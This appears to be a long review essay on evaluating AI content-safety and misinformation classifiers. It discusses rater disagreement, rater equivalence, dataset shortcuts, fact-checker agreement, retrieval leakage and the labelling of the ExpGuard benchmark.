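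They also applied it to CREDBANK, a collection of 1,377 news events, each rated for credibility by 30 crowd workers based on related tweets. An existing classifier used the language of the tweets to predict how many workers would call an event "certainly accurate", and sorted the events into four bands. Its published precision and recall were between 50% and 75%, but knowing an event's band was almost no help in predicting how a worker would label it. About 80% of all labels were "certainly accurate", and that share ranged only from 77.6% to 83.1% across the four bands. The classifier's rater equivalence was 0.48, which means it did only as well as asking one crowd worker about 48% of the events and guessing the average for the rest.

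The same calculation can also favour a classifier. It found an early model from Google's Jigsaw unit, which detects personal attacks in Wikipedia comments, equivalent to 4.24 human raters, and to 7.63 after the model's probabilities were adjusted to match observed frequencies. Jigsaw's own comparison had put the model between three and five raters, but it used the majority judgement of ten raters as the reference and a different sample of comments.

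Rater equivalence is easier to interpret than F1 alone and would be a useful addition to most model cards, but its value depends on the raters. Matching seven crowd workers on the pension answer means little if none of them knows what counts as advice under the policy. And if the raters share a false belief, a high score is not evidence that the classifier's labels are correct.

### Soft labels and split test sets

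Developers have started to build parts of this view into their products. *Bielik Guard* (Wróbel, Kowalski and colleagues, 2026) describes two small classifiers for Polish text. More than 1,500 volunteers rated 6,885 texts in five categories, with seven or eight ratings per text on average. The team trained the models on soft labels, which record the percentage of raters who put a text in a category, so a text that 66% of raters called hateful has a different target from one that all of them did. The team also declined to report agreement statistics, arguing that such statistics assume a single correct label.

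That last choice is hard to defend, because Röttger and colleagues calculated kappa for raters' personal opinions without assuming that any of them was correct. The larger model's F1 was 91.5% for sexual content and 66.7% for hate. Wróbel and colleagues suggest that hate is more subjective, which is plausible, but without agreement figures a reader can't tell how much of the gap is due to the raters rather than the model. Wróbel and colleagues could find out by calculating rater equivalence from the data they already have.

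The scoring also uses hard labels. To calculate F1, the team counted a text as hateful if at least 60% of raters said so, but counted the model as flagging it if the model predicted at least 50%. A model that predicted every percentage perfectly would therefore be marked wrong on every text that between 50% and 60% of raters called hateful. For a separate test on 3,000 real user prompts, two annotators labelled each flagged prompt and a third settled their disagreements, which is the usual way to get a single label.

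Some of the gain from soft labels may come from having the classifier give a probability instead of a yes or no. *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026) had 100 people rate the harmfulness of 150 prompts, mostly borderline ones, on a scale from 0 to 100. The yes-or-no answers of the guard model WildGuard were off from people's ratings by 40 points on average, slightly worse than random guessing at 39. Its probabilities were still poor, off by 36 points, while GPT-4.1 was off by 26 without being given any examples.

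A single test can also use both kinds of scoring. Ruiz, Agustoslu and Schwemmer (2025), in *Rethinking Ground Truth*, used 300 posts that TikTok had removed around a German state election, with human answers to five questions about each. They divided the questions by Krippendorff's alpha, an agreement measure on which 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, using a threshold of 0.667. Agreement was above the threshold on whether a post was political (0.81) and whether it concerned Saxony (0.74), so for these questions the researchers took a majority vote and calculated F1. Agreement was below it on whether a post was intolerant (0.48) and on two questions about entertainment value. For these, they compared the model's average answer over five runs with the share of people who said yes, using two distance measures.

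One of these is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the share of runs in which the model says yes and the share of people who do. If three people out of five call a post intolerant, a model that says yes in three runs out of five scores 0, the best possible, and a model that says yes every time scores (1 − 0.6)² = 0.16. Google's largest and medium-sized Gemma 3 models both had an F1 of 95% at spotting political posts. On intolerance, the largest model's Brier score was 0.31 and the medium model's was 0.17. A model that always answered 50% would score 0.25 at worst, so the largest model's confidence made its score worse than if it had answered 50% every time.

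Ruiz and colleagues conclude that larger models often handle disagreement worse than medium-sized ones. The evidence is thin, since the largest Qwen model they tested had the best score in its family on most of the contested measures. A bigger limitation for policy teams is that they split the test by question, not by item. An open call to expel a minority and an ambiguous joke about one are therefore both counted as contested, although raters may be unanimous about the first.

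### Sending contested items to people

If disagreement between human raters contains information, a platform could use it to decide which items a person should see. Raters can't label every message first, so the platform needs to predict where they would disagree. Wawer and Chudziak (2026), in *Knowing When to Escalate*, tried using a panel of language models to do this.

The researchers gave one model, GPT-5.4-Nano, five prompts, each with its own focus: harm, context, community norms, free expression or the law. Each of the five resulting agents decided whether to keep or remove a post and wrote out its reasons. The researchers used a second model to turn the reasons into vectors and measured how similar they were. They then sorted the posts into four groups, based on whether at least four agents agreed on the decision and whether the agents' reasons were similar.

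The researchers were most interested in posts where the agents gave similar reasons but reached different decisions. They expected these posts to involve conflicts of values, in which everyone sees the same features but weighs them differently. On 1,000 items from a public hate speech dataset, human raters disagreed most about this group. Their average disagreement, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.81, compared with 0.73 where both the agents' reasons and decisions differed.

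The main test was to pick out the quarter of items on which people disagreed most. The method achieved an F1 of 59% and an AUROC of 0.72. AUROC is the chance that a random contested item ranks above a random uncontested one, so guessing would score 0.5. The best of five simpler signals, such as how evenly the agents' votes were split or a single agent's stated confidence, reached 51% and 0.68. A classifier trained on 200 items with known human disagreement reached 56% and 0.73. When the five prompts were identical, the method's F1 fell to 50% and its advantage disappeared, so the gain came from the different perspectives and not from asking five times.

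An F1 of 59% is modest. Human disagreement averaged 0.59 on posts where the agents agreed for similar reasons, well above the 0.34 on posts where they agreed for different reasons. This counts against the underlying theory, which treats the first group as the safest to automate, although that group had only 41 posts. The agents also failed to reach four-fifths agreement on 762 of the 1,000 posts, so a platform that escalated every such split would send about three-quarters of all posts to reviewers.

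Wawer and Chudziak acknowledge that their method doesn't show why people disagree, since missing context or a careless rater would produce the same signal as a clash of values. They also acknowledge that they did not test it with professional moderators. Nobody yet knows whether the reviewers who received these posts would make better decisions.

### A platform has to give one ruling

One objection to scores based on divided opinion is that they seem to measure something no platform can deliver. A platform must either allow or block an answer about ibuprofen, even when people disagree about which it should do.

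This confuses a classifier's ruling with its score. In the example with five answers, the classifier with the highest possible score gives one firm ruling on each answer and always sides with the majority. Scoring against individual raters changes only how much each error lowers the score. It also lets a manager see how many people even the best rulings would leave dissatisfied, which a majority vote hides. A company might reasonably decide not to moderate a category if no available process produced rulings that people agreed with at least 80% of the time, much as many newspapers closed their comment sections.

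A better version of the objection is that the standard depends on who has authority over the rule. If a forum bans whatever its members find offensive, the members decide what breaks the rule, and a split among them is a real feature of the post. OpenAI's rule about tailored advice is different because OpenAI wrote it and can say what "tailored" means. If its policy experts rule that a standard adult dose is not tailored, then a rater who flags the ibuprofen answer has made a mistake, and a classifier should get no credit for agreeing with that rater. This is the argument for prescriptive annotation. Scoring against one rater at a time is still useful here, but the raters should be the policy experts, and only the splits that remain after they have discussed the rule should count.

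### Careless raters

The mathematics behind the view depends on each label reflecting what the rater thinks. Some labels are mistakes, which can happen when a rater is tired, clicks the wrong button or misunderstands the task. These labels should not count towards the score as minority opinions.

Random labelling mistakes do limited damage. If 10% of labels flip at random, a true agreement of 68% falls to 64.4% and one of 56% falls to 54.8%, so every score moves towards 50% but the order of the classifiers stays the same. Misunderstandings shared by the labellers are worse because they can give the less accurate classifier a higher score.

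Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, studied 350 chatbot conversations, each rated by 123 people who were asked to judge only the chatbot's reply. For each rater, the researchers fitted a small set of readable rules that predicted the rater's labels, and compared them with rules fitted to experts' labels. They found that some raters consistently marked safe replies as unsafe because the user had said something harmful. A classifier that made the same mistake would be scored as correct against those raters' labels.

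Better training or a clearer policy can remove some disagreement, but Oesterling and colleagues add a third source, differences in values, which requires deciding whose view to include. They admit that these differences are hard to separate from unclear wording, because clarifying a vague rule often means choosing between values. For instance, the policy in their dataset did not settle whether a chatbot may change the subject instead of refusing.

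Other evidence on how much disagreement is error is mixed. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) examines a hate speech dataset in which raters also highlighted the words behind their decision. When two raters disagreed on whether a post was hateful or merely offensive, 73% of the pairs had highlighted substantially the same words. These raters seem to have noticed the same thing but applied different thresholds for what counts as hateful, although the same pattern would appear if one of them had highlighted the right words and then chosen the wrong label.

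*Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026) supports the objection. Three people disagreed about non-violent crime in about 301 of every 1,000 conversations, while three language models given the same detailed definition disagreed in 84. When the researchers read the cases where the human majority differed from the model majority, they found that annotators often put a conversation in a neighbouring category, such as financial harm, and then didn't count it as non-violent crime, though it could belong to both. The models may agree partly because they share training data, but this human error had nothing to do with values.

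A team that wants to score against individual raters should therefore first remove the labels that come from misreading the instructions. It can test for misreading, without removing raters who merely disagree, by including a few items with an undisputed answer, such as a polite refusal to a vile request.

### Whose judgement counts

Even careful raters can represent only the group they come from. Li and colleagues found that people with more experience of online abuse gave higher harm ratings, while more educated, male and liberal people gave lower ones. These effects were small. Raters' traits alone explained about 2% of the variation in ratings, or about 7% when the researchers allowed traits to interact. Features of the prompt explained 27%. All the raters lived in the United States, so a wider pool might show larger differences.

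Small average effects can still determine the label of a borderline item. In the conversations that Oesterling and colleagues studied, one chatbot reply suggested tea for a cough, which could be read as medical advice. Most college-educated raters labelled it unsafe, and most of those with a high school education or less labelled it safe. One example proves little about education, but a classifier that labelled the reply safe would be wrong by the first group's majority label and right by the second's.

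A developer can calculate and publish the score and the rater equivalence separately for each group. The same classifier could do well with one group and badly with another, and separate results would let readers see this. Someone still has to decide whether a rule on medical advice should follow the judgement of the company's policy experts, doctors or the people who ask the questions.

For some categories, the people judging must know the subject. A hundred ordinary readers could settle whether the paragraph about red wine would give the public a false impression of certainty, but not whether wine protects the heart. Wróbel and colleagues, who otherwise treat safety as a matter of social consensus, left disinformation out of their categories partly because judging it takes factual knowledge that may change.

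## The view that misinformation cannot be scored without outside evidence

Some researchers think that properly scoring a misinformation classifier requires evidence from outside the text. For example, a clearer policy or a larger panel of raters cannot establish whether a daily glass of red wine protects the heart.

Their argument applies even when every reference label is correct. *Truth over Tricks* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example "The capital of Greece is Thessaloniki", which is calm, grammatical and one word away from a true sentence. To label it correctly, a classifier must have learned the fact in training or look it up. A classifier that does neither can still score well on a benchmark whose false items happen to be angrier than the true ones or to concern different topics, but its score then measures how well it has learned a quirk of the test set.

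### Shortcuts in the test sets

Researchers call such quirks shortcuts. To find out how common they are, Thibault, Curtis and colleagues (2024), in *A Guide to Misinformation Detection Data and Evaluation*, collected 75 misinformation datasets and examined 45 of them in detail. Of those 45, 36 contain claims of one or two sentences and 9 contain paragraphs.

The keyword test used a simple model that predicted whether an item was true or false from only the 40 most frequent words in its dataset, excluding words like "the". Guessing would give a macro F1 of about 50%, and the model did far better than that on six of the claim sets and six of the paragraph sets. In one of these sets, TruthSeeker2023, nearly all tweets that mention a politician are labeled false, with more variation only for Trump. Tweets containing "vaccines" or "pfizer" are consistently labeled false, and those containing "marijuana"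 or "wealth" are always labeled true. A classifier trained on this set could do well on its test items by labeling every tweet that mentions Pfizer false.

The date test gave a model only an item's publication date, or the first three digits of a tweet's ID number, which encode the time. Dates can predict labels if researchers collected the false items in one period and the true ones in another. On two datasets, Twitter15 and Twitter16, the date alone gave an F1 above 80%. An early 2024 version of GPT-4 that read the tweets and could search the web got 58% and 49%. Those GPT-4 scores are now out of date, but they show that ranking by F1 would have put a model that had only the date above one that read the text. Most of the 75 datasets lack dates, so nobody can run this test on them.

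Wan and colleagues tested detectors on data where a stylistic shortcut stops working. They had a language model rewrite true and false items from 16 datasets in different styles without changing the facts. In the training data, style correlated with the label, so a detector could separate true from false by, for example, whether the words were simple or complex. In the test data, the researchers reversed the correlation. The table gives average accuracy in per cent.

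| Detector | Original items | Tone reversed | Word choice reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT (trained on the data) | 78.1 | 8.8 | 7.0 |
| DeBERTa (trained on the data) | 80.2 | 6.7 | 6.4 |
| Llama 3 (prompted only) | 58.8 | 56.4 | 56.9 |
| Mistral (prompted only) | 53.9 | 54.3 | 54.3 |

An accuracy of 7% is far worse than guessing, so the trained detectors must have followed the style almost every time. Wan and colleagues built this shortcut in on purpose, so the figures show what a detector learns when a shortcut is available, not how strong the shortcuts in ordinary benchmarks are. When the researchers used cues that were already in the data, the results varied a lot. Reversing the style cue cut DeBERTa's accuracy from 97.8% to 14.1% on one set of factual claims but made no difference on five other sets. The accuracy of the two prompted language models hardly changed, but it started not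 far above chance, so they had little accuracy to lose.

### Claims that nobody could check

Removing shortcuts doesn't help if the text leaves out what a reader needs to know. Thibault and colleagues had eight experts sort 1,230 claims, about 42 from each of 29 datasets. The experts labeled each claim as checkable as written, checkable with a web search, or too vague to check. "The senator said the earth is flat" is too vague because it doesn't identify the senator.

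All eight experts found that at least half of the claims could not be checked without a search. A language model that sorted 8,700 claims by the same rules produced the same result. Even with a search, most of the datasets missed the researchers' pass mark, which was for three-quarters of the claims to be checkable. The researchers considered this mark generous, since the remaining quarter could easily hide a difference of two or three points between classifiers. The language model classed a larger share of claims as checkable in the paragraph datasets, probably because longer texts supply more context.

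These results limit how accurate a classifier can be when it has only the text, as most safety classifiers do. Suppose a test set has equal numbers of true and false claims, half of each cannot be checked from the text, and the classifier has no search tool. If it gets every checkable claim right and guesses on the rest, its expected accuracy is 50% + 25% = 75%. A classifier that scores 90% must be using something else, perhaps a shortcut or a published fact-check in its training data.

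### When a sound answer counts as an error

Thibault and colleagues also argue that accuracy and F1 against category labels are no longer enough for generative models, which produce explanations with their verdicts. They found that GPT-4's explanations for answers marked wrong were often sound. One claim in FEVER, a set of claims based on Wikipedia, was "Vietnam is a place". GPT-4's objection was that Vietnam is a country, not just a place. Another dataset contained a statement that PolitiFact, an American fact-checking site, had rated false because it came from a fake video. The dataset didn't mention the video, and the statement was true on its own.

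To see how often this happens, two experts read GPT-4's reasoning on claims from three datasets. In LIAR-New, a set of PolitiFact claims, they reviewed 100 cases where GPT-4's answer differed from the label, and agreed that the reasoning was valid in 55 and invalid in 30. The figures were 38 and 34 out of 100 for FEVER, and 39 and 3 out of 70 for a set of COVID-19 claims. When GPT-4's answer matched the label, the experts agreed that the reasoning was invalid in only 1 of 200 cases.

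A model's score against the labels is therefore closer to a minimum than to an estimate of its accuracy. If a model matches 70 of 100 labels and 55% of its mismatches are valid, as in LIAR-New, it also gave sound answers to 16 or 17 of the other 30 claims, and its real success rate is about 86%. Another model that matches 74 labels may be no more accurate.

This argument is stronger for a chatbot that explains itself than for a classifier that only flags text. The objection about Vietnam is reasonable, but a platform that acted on the verdict would remove a true sentence, so the verdict should count as an error in the F1 score. The statement from the fake video is different, because the label is wrong for the text the classifier saw. The 55% figure includes both kinds of mismatch, so it overstates the share of bad labels.

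As an alternative, Thibault and colleagues gave a later version of GPT-4 the model's explanation and a professional fact-checking article, and had it rate from 0 to 10 how far the two contradicted each other. When ratings of 3 or less counted as a pass, this scorer agreed with the experts' final judgements 68% of the time on LIAR-New. The two experts had initially agreed with each other only 60% of the time. But the researchers chose the cut-off that worked best on those same items, so the 68% is somewhat inflated, and they advise against using the scorer as the main measure. Their most practical suggestion takes less work and is that anyone who reports a score should first read at least 25 random items that the model got right and 25 that it got wrong.

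Looking for contradictions seems better than looking for similarity. *Beyond Verdicts* (2026) compares models' reasoning about scientific claims with human fact-checkers' reasoning. GPT-5's reasoning matched the fact-checkers' in only 19% of 158 cases, but in another 63% the paper rates it as different but still fully relevant and sufficient.

### Scores with retrieved evidence

Giving a model a search tool is the obvious way to supply outside evidence, but it makes accuracy harder to measure, because the model may find the answers it is being scored against. *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 models on more than 6,000 claims from PolitiFact, which rates claims on a six-point scale from "True" to "Pants on Fire". Standard models without search got a macro F1 of only about 10% to 30%. Web search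 raised GPT-4o's score by 50 points but did not help Google's Gemini models, which hardly ever cited a source.

The models did best when the researchers gave them summaries of PolitiFact's own articles, with GPT-4o reaching 90%. DeVerna and colleagues conclude that access to the right information limits the models more than their reasoning does. But every summary ended with PolitiFact's verdict, and the correct summary was among the top three results for 96% of claims. The model could therefore score well by finding the summary that matched the claim and copying its rating. The same happens on the open web, where 46% of GPT-4o's answers linked to the PolitiFact article that supplied the label. Newer models may well search better, but they would also find more published verdicts.

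One way to deal with this is to hide the verdicts. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Fact-Checking LLMs on Multilingual Evidence* (2026), a language model deletes every sentence of a fact-checking article that states or strongly implies the verdict. This is a fairer test, although the remaining text still contains evidence that a professional found and selected, which nobody has done for a new claim.

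Fact-checking accuracy can be much lower when a model has to search for evidence than when people have selected it in advance. In *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) tested one small open model on 293 claims under two conditions. The model first searched a small store of passages chosen by human annotators, then full collections that included some 20 million Wikipedia passages. Accuracy was 17 to 29 points lower with the full collections, and letting the model plan several rounds of searches did not recover the loss. A larger model might lose less, but its score with selected passages would still be weak evidence of its accuracy with full collections.

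The system sometimes failed even when it had the evidence it needed. In the easy condition, it answered "not enough information" for 34 claims that the evidence settled, and it had all the evidence for 33 of them. The model did not reach a decision on 15 of the 33. It did on the other 18, but automatic checks overturned its decisions. One claim stated that Labor Day is incapable of honouring workers' contributions. The model found the right passage and reasoned that the claim was refuted, but then entered "supported" as its verdict. Because no passage backed this verdict, the checks changed it to "not enough information". An accuracy figure would count this as an ordinary error, which might lead a developer to improve the search even though it had worked. Pavlíček and colleagues therefore recommend separate scores for finding evidence, judging it and checking the verdict.

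The red wine claim would be even harder, because the studies conflict. Pavlíček and colleagues note that in a recent competition on real-world claims, no system scored above 0.1 for claims with conflicting or insufficient evidence, on a scale from 0 to 1.

Evidence can also show that a reference label is out of date. In *CAAFC* (2026), a test of an automated fact-checker, 375 dataset labels conflicted with evidence from a different time. Annotators examined 100 of these cases and largely preferred the newly retrieved evidence and the model's label. *CAAFC* removed the conflicting items before calculating its final scores, which was reasonable but also excluded many of the claims for which time matters most.

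### How far fact-checkers agree

People have to judge what the evidence shows, so this approach works only if competent people who examine the same evidence reach the same verdict. In *"Fact-checking" fact checkers*, Lee, Xiong and colleagues (2023) compared the American sites Snopes and PolitiFact on 749 claims that both seemed to have checked. The sites gave the same rating to 521 of them, or 69.6%.

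The other 228 cases are more reassuring than that figure suggests, because only one was a real contradiction. In that case, the two sites disagreed over whether "anyone" in a sentence by the politician Ben Carson meant immigrants or all Americans. Lee and colleagues attribute 98 cases to differences between the rating scales, since Snopes has extra categories such as "Miscaptioned". Another 59 came from differences in focus. For example, Snopes rated a claim that members of Congress had voted themselves a 21% pay rise as false, while PolitiFact rated it mostly false because their office budgets had gone up. In 57 cases the two claims were not really the same, and in 13 Snopes rated a claim unproven and PolitiFact rated it false.

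This is good evidence that the two sites seldom disagree about facts. But a classifier is scored on labels, and one that reproduced every Snopes rating would score only about 70% against PolitiFact's. Dropping the 57 mismatched pairs would raise this only to 75% (521 of 692). Merging "mostly true" with "true" and "mostly false" with "false" raises agreement on the original 749 claims only to 74.2%.

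Earlier comparisons were smaller and gave similar figures. *FACTors* (Altuncu, Başkent and colleagues, 2025) cites one in which PolitiFact and the Washington Post's Fact Checker agreed on 49 of 77 shared claims, and another in which Brazilian fact-checkers agreed on 97 of 142. According to Lee and colleagues, PolitiFact and the Fact Checker agreed on obvious truths and falsehoods but less often on claims in between.

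Claims covered by several fact-checkers may also be easier to judge than average. *Political Fact-Checking Efforts are Constrained by Deficiencies in Coverage, Speed, and Reach* (2024) found that such stories appeared to be the most prominent and the easiest to debunk. Agreement on a disputed question of nutrition could be much lower.

### Raters who look for evidence

There are too few fact-checkers to label everything, so several groups have tested whether ordinary people can do the labeling if they have to look for evidence first. Resnick, Alfayez and colleagues (2021), in *Searching For or Reviewing Evidence Improves Crowdworkers' Misinformation Judgments*, had crowd workers rate how misleading 368 news articles were on a seven-point scale. One group only read the article. A second also had to search for evidence and submit the best link they found, and a third reviewed links the second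 group had submitted. Each group contributed 54 ratings per article, split evenly between liberals, moderates and conservatives. Four journalists, who also had to search for evidence, rated the same articles.

Workers predicted journalists' ratings better when they were required to search. Without a search, it took about eight workers to predict a journalist's rating as well as another journalist could, and 54 workers could not match two journalists. With a search, three to four workers matched one journalist and about 15 matched three. This is the same calculation as rater equivalence, with journalists' ratings as the target. The correlation between liberals' and conservatives' average ratings also rose, from 0.82 without a search to 0.88 with individual searches and 0.90 with shared links.

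Shared links made workers more consistent but were less useful for large panels. Among workers given shared links, a panel of 54 could not match three journalists. Resnick and colleagues suspect that people who read the same links made the same mistakes, which averaging cannot remove.

The experiment has two weaknesses. More people dropped out of the search group or failed its qualifying test, so those who stayed may already have been more careful. The journalists had all looked for evidence, yet their ratings correlated with each other at only 0.65. "Misleading" is broader than "false", since an article can mislead through a question or an omission, and evidence alone doesn't settle how much that matters.

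A 2021 study by Allen and colleagues is harder to reconcile with the view that raters need outside evidence. As Resnick and colleagues describe it, lay raters saw only headlines and opening sentences, yet their average rating identified misinformation fairly well. Some raters probably knew the facts already. Others may have gone by tone or topic, as a classifier does, which can work on a given set of articles. Resnick and colleagues used the same articles along with others, and found that judgements were better when raters searched than when they didn't.

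Roitero, Soprano and colleagues (2020), in *Can The Crowd Identify Misinformation Objectively?*, also kept the experts' verdicts from their workers, who judged 180 political statements using a search engine that left out the websites containing those verdicts. Individual workers often disagreed, but their combined ratings correlated well with the experts' once the researchers merged neighbouring points on the scale. Soprano's doctoral thesis, *In Crowd Veritas* (2023, revised 2025), brings together this and later experiments. It concludes that non-experts' judgements often align with experts' and vary in quality with timing and experience.

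### Models that agree with each other

Developers increasingly use language models instead of crowd workers to label data, and take agreement between models as a sign that the labels are sound. A study of breast-cancer videos shows why this can mislead. In *How You Ask Shapes What You Get*, Jamie, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026) collected 9,020 TikTok search results and used GPT-5.4-nano to judge, from one screenshot per video, whether each video contained cancer misinformation. They compared its labels with those of two other models and, for 50 videos, with human labels.

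| Pair | Items | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3.1 Pro | 386 | 0.87 |
| GPT-5.4-nano and each of the other models | 386 | 0.73 |
| GPT-5.4-nano and human labels | 50 | 0.75 |
| GPT-5.4-mini and human labels | 50 | 0.73 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and human labels | 50 | 0.64 |

GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini agreed with each other more than either agreed with the human labels. Both missed about a third of the videos that people had labelled as misinformation, so their agreement seems to reflect a shared tendency to under-flag. The pattern does not hold for GPT-5.4-nano, the model that produced the study's results. The two samples also differ, so the kappas are only roughly comparable.

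The 50 human labels are also too few to measure recall precisely. Only 19 of the videos were misinformation according to those labels, and GPT-5.4-nano detected 16 of them, a recall of 84%. Its true recall could plausibly be from about 62% to 94%.

This matters for the study's main result, which is that searches phrased in the language of alternative medicine returned misinformation in about 54% of relevant results, compared with 6% to 7% for clinical searches. If the model tends to flag any video about herbal remedies, whatever the video claims, the gap would look larger than it is, though error is unlikely to explain all of it. Jamie and colleagues acknowledge that the human sample is too small to give separate error rates for each type of search, so this remains possible. The same worry applies to ExpGuard's misinformation labels, which also came from language models.

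### Policies that list false claims

People who think a precise policy determines the correct label can respond by proposing a list of specific false claims. Raters and classifiers would then only have to match content against the list.

Platforms have worked this way. Twitter's COVID-19 rules prohibited particular kinds of false claim, including tweets that "misrepresent the protective effect of vaccines", as Resnick and colleagues report. At Facebook, outside organisations checked specific claims, and the company decided whether a given post repeated one of them. The 90% that GPT-4o achieved with PolitiFact's summaries is rather good evidence that it can do this kind of matching, though it is weak evidence that a model can judge truth.

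But the list has to be specific. To apply Twitter's rule, a moderator must already know what protection the vaccines give, because deciding whether a post "misrepresents" it requires judging whether the post is true. A rule against saying that vaccines give no protection at all would come much closer to simply matching posts against the list.

Matching also produces errors. Lee and colleagues' software treated 749 pairs as the same claim, but at least 57 of them were not. It paired "Five people died" during the attack on the US Capitol, which is true, with "Only one person died", which is false. A classifier that matches on topic and general wording would flag the true claim. A good test set for a claim list therefore needs near misses like this one, as well as texts that quote a listed claim to correct it.

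When the evidence on a subject is still changing, a policy can name an authority and a date. A rule might prohibit any text that contradicts a particular health agency's guidance on alcohol as it stood on 1 December 2026. If the agency later changes its advice, the old labels are still correct under the old rule, and the policy's owner can issue a new version. The choice of authority and date can decide the label. On 9 April 2021, Snopes rated as unproven a claim that the rapper DMX had been vaccinated days before a heart attack. PolitiFact rated it false three days later.

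Such a rule makes the score reliable by changing what it measures. An F1 of 95% then means that the classifier is good at spotting contradictions of the agency's guidance, and if the guidance is wrong, the classifier will suppress correct statements. The paragraph about red wine might also pass if it cites real studies and never contradicts the guidance outright, even though it leaves readers with a false impression.

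The more serious weakness is that fact-checkers reach only some of the claims that circulate. Suppose 1,000 posts on a platform contain a false claim, 300 of them repeat a claim on the list, and the classifier flags 270 of those. Its recall is 90% under the policy, but it has caught only 27% of the posts with false claims. The platform can calculate the first figure by matching posts against its list, but someone has to find and check the other 700 posts to calculate the second.

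## Whether labels for professional advice reflect the policy's intent

With professional advice, people can agree on every fact about an answer and still label it differently because they have different rules in mind. Suppose the chatbot answers the question about ibuprofen and back pain with the usual over-the-counter adult dose, one or two 200 mg tablets up to three times a day. A rule against any dosing information prohibits this answer. A rule against tailored advice without a licensed professional probably permits it, since the dose is the same for every adult. A rule against harmful advice also permits it, unless the user has mentioned something like kidney disease that makes the usual dose dangerous.

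Each of these rules suits a different kind of organization. A furniture shop may not want its chatbot to discuss doses at all. A health website may be willing to publish standard doses but want a pharmacist involved before anyone adjusts them for a particular person. The developer of a general-purpose assistant may care only whether the advice could hurt someone. The invented table below adds two more replies.

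| Reply | No dosing information | No tailored advice without a professional | No harmful advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the usual adult dose | violates | permitted | permitted |
| Tells a 68-year-old with mild pain to start with one 200 mg tablet | violates | violates | permitted |
| States that ibuprofen is safe for people with kidney disease | permitted | permitted | violates |

A classifier that flags the two replies with a dose and passes the one about kidney disease scores 100% under the dosing rule, 67% under the tailored-advice rule and 0% under the harm rule. Its accuracy on advice therefore means little unless the reader knows which rule the labels follow. ExpGuard and Aegis 2.0 both have an advice category, but largely left its meaning to whoever assigned the labels.

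### How ExpGuard's items got their labels

Choi and colleagues, several of whom work at the South Korean online bank KakaoBank, presented ExpGuard at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026. The classifier is designed to recognise harmful requests phrased in technical language. One example is a request for ways to hide large "haircuts", which in finance are reductions in an asset's assumed value to allow for risk. They built the specialised part of the dataset in five steps.

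1. A program collected about 766,000 page titles from Wikipedia's finance, healthcare and law categories, and removed people, organisations and places. GPT-4o picked out terms that could feature in harmful instructions. Three people then voted on these, leaving 2,646 terms.
2. GPT-4o wrote harmful prompts around each term, with instructions to use technical vocabulary and avoid openly harmful words. It also wrote harmless prompts from Wikipedia articles.
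3. Mistral-7B, an older model that refuses less often than newer ones, answered some of the prompts. Another model, Gemma 3, wrote refusals.
4. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen2.5-Max each wrote out their reasoning and chose one of the thirteen harm categories or "Unharmful". The team kept an item only if at least two models chose the same category. It also dropped items where the winning label contradicted what the item was meant to be.
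5. The team removed near-duplicates.

This produced 22,182 specialised items, and the team added 36,746 general ones from existing datasets and real conversations. The test set has 964 items on finance, 771 on medicine and 540 on law.

The vote removed 4.8% of the specialised items because no two models assigned them the same category. An item could be removed even if all three models classified it as harmful. The vote removed 8.3% of the items in medicine, where most of the advice items are, compared with 3.6% in law and 2.0% in finance. All three models assigned the same category to 76% of the financial items and 69% of the legal ones, but only 50% of the medical ones.

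Removing these items makes the labels more consistent but the test less realistic. A classifier in use will meet questions that could be advice, fraud or neither, and a policy's owner would most need to rule on those. Step 4 checks items against what they were meant to be, but that intent comes from the instructions to GPT-4o, and there was no written policy on advice for the labels to reflect.

### What the F1 scores measure

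The table gives test-set F1 scores, in per cent, for ExpGuard and some of the classifiers Choi and colleagues compared it with. Aegis Guard is an earlier pair of classifiers from NVIDIA.

| Classifier | Finance prompts | Medical prompts | Legal prompts | All prompts | All responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExpGuard | 94.1 | 91.2 | 94.6 | 93.3 | 92.7 |
| WildGuard | 84.8 | 81.0 | 88.0 | 84.4 | 77.4 |
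| Aegis Guard (defensive) | 84.8 | 77.7 | 85.7 | 82.9 | 87.2 |
| Aegis Guard (permissive) | 73.1 | 62.3 | 75.5 | 70.5 | 73.9 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 74.3 | 69.1 | 67.5 | 71.1 | 84.2 |
| ShieldGemma | 2.4 | 38.5 | 11.8 | 17.3 | 9.3 |
| Azure AI Content Safety | 6.0 | 21.7 | 18.7 | 14.1 | 2.6 |
| OpenAI Moderation API | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.6 |

ExpGuard scores 8.9 points higher than WildGuard on prompts. When the team retrained ExpGuard without the finance, medicine and law data, its score fell to 85.3%, less than a point above WildGuard. Almost all of its lead therefore comes from training on items that went through the same pipeline as the test. ExpGuard may have learned from those items to understand technical language, or it may have learned what GPT-4o's harmful prompts look like and how the three models vote. The scores are consistent with both explanations. On responses, ExpGuard still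 scored 92.0% without the specialised data, so its lead there must come from something else.

These figures don't measure accuracy on advice separately, because ExpGuard outputs only "safe" or "unsafe" and the F1 scores combine all the harm categories within a field. An F1 of 91.2% on medical prompts is possible with a recall of only 84% if the classifier raises no false alarms. About 27% of the harmful medical items in the full dataset are labelled as unqualified advice. If the test set has the same mix and every miss was an advice item, ExpGuard would be catching only about 40% of the advice items. This worst case is probably far from the truth, but a separate score for advice would rule it out.

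A developer would also have no obvious way to specify which of the three rules about doses ExpGuard should apply, because its standard prompt lists the same thirteen category names without definitions.

### What the bankers checked

Three experts who work at a bank, all co-authors of the paper, reviewed the financial part of the test set. They saw each item next to the label from the three models and gave their own label. They checked one another's decisions, and a label became final if two of them agreed on it. Cohen's kappa between their labels and the models' was 0.89 for prompts and 0.98 for responses. Choi and colleagues see this as strong support for their labelling method and a reason to trust the medical and legal labels, which no doctor or lawyer checked.

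The kappas are probably somewhat inflated, because people who see a proposed label tend to accept it. Having the experts label even 100 of the items without seeing the models' answers would have given a better estimate.

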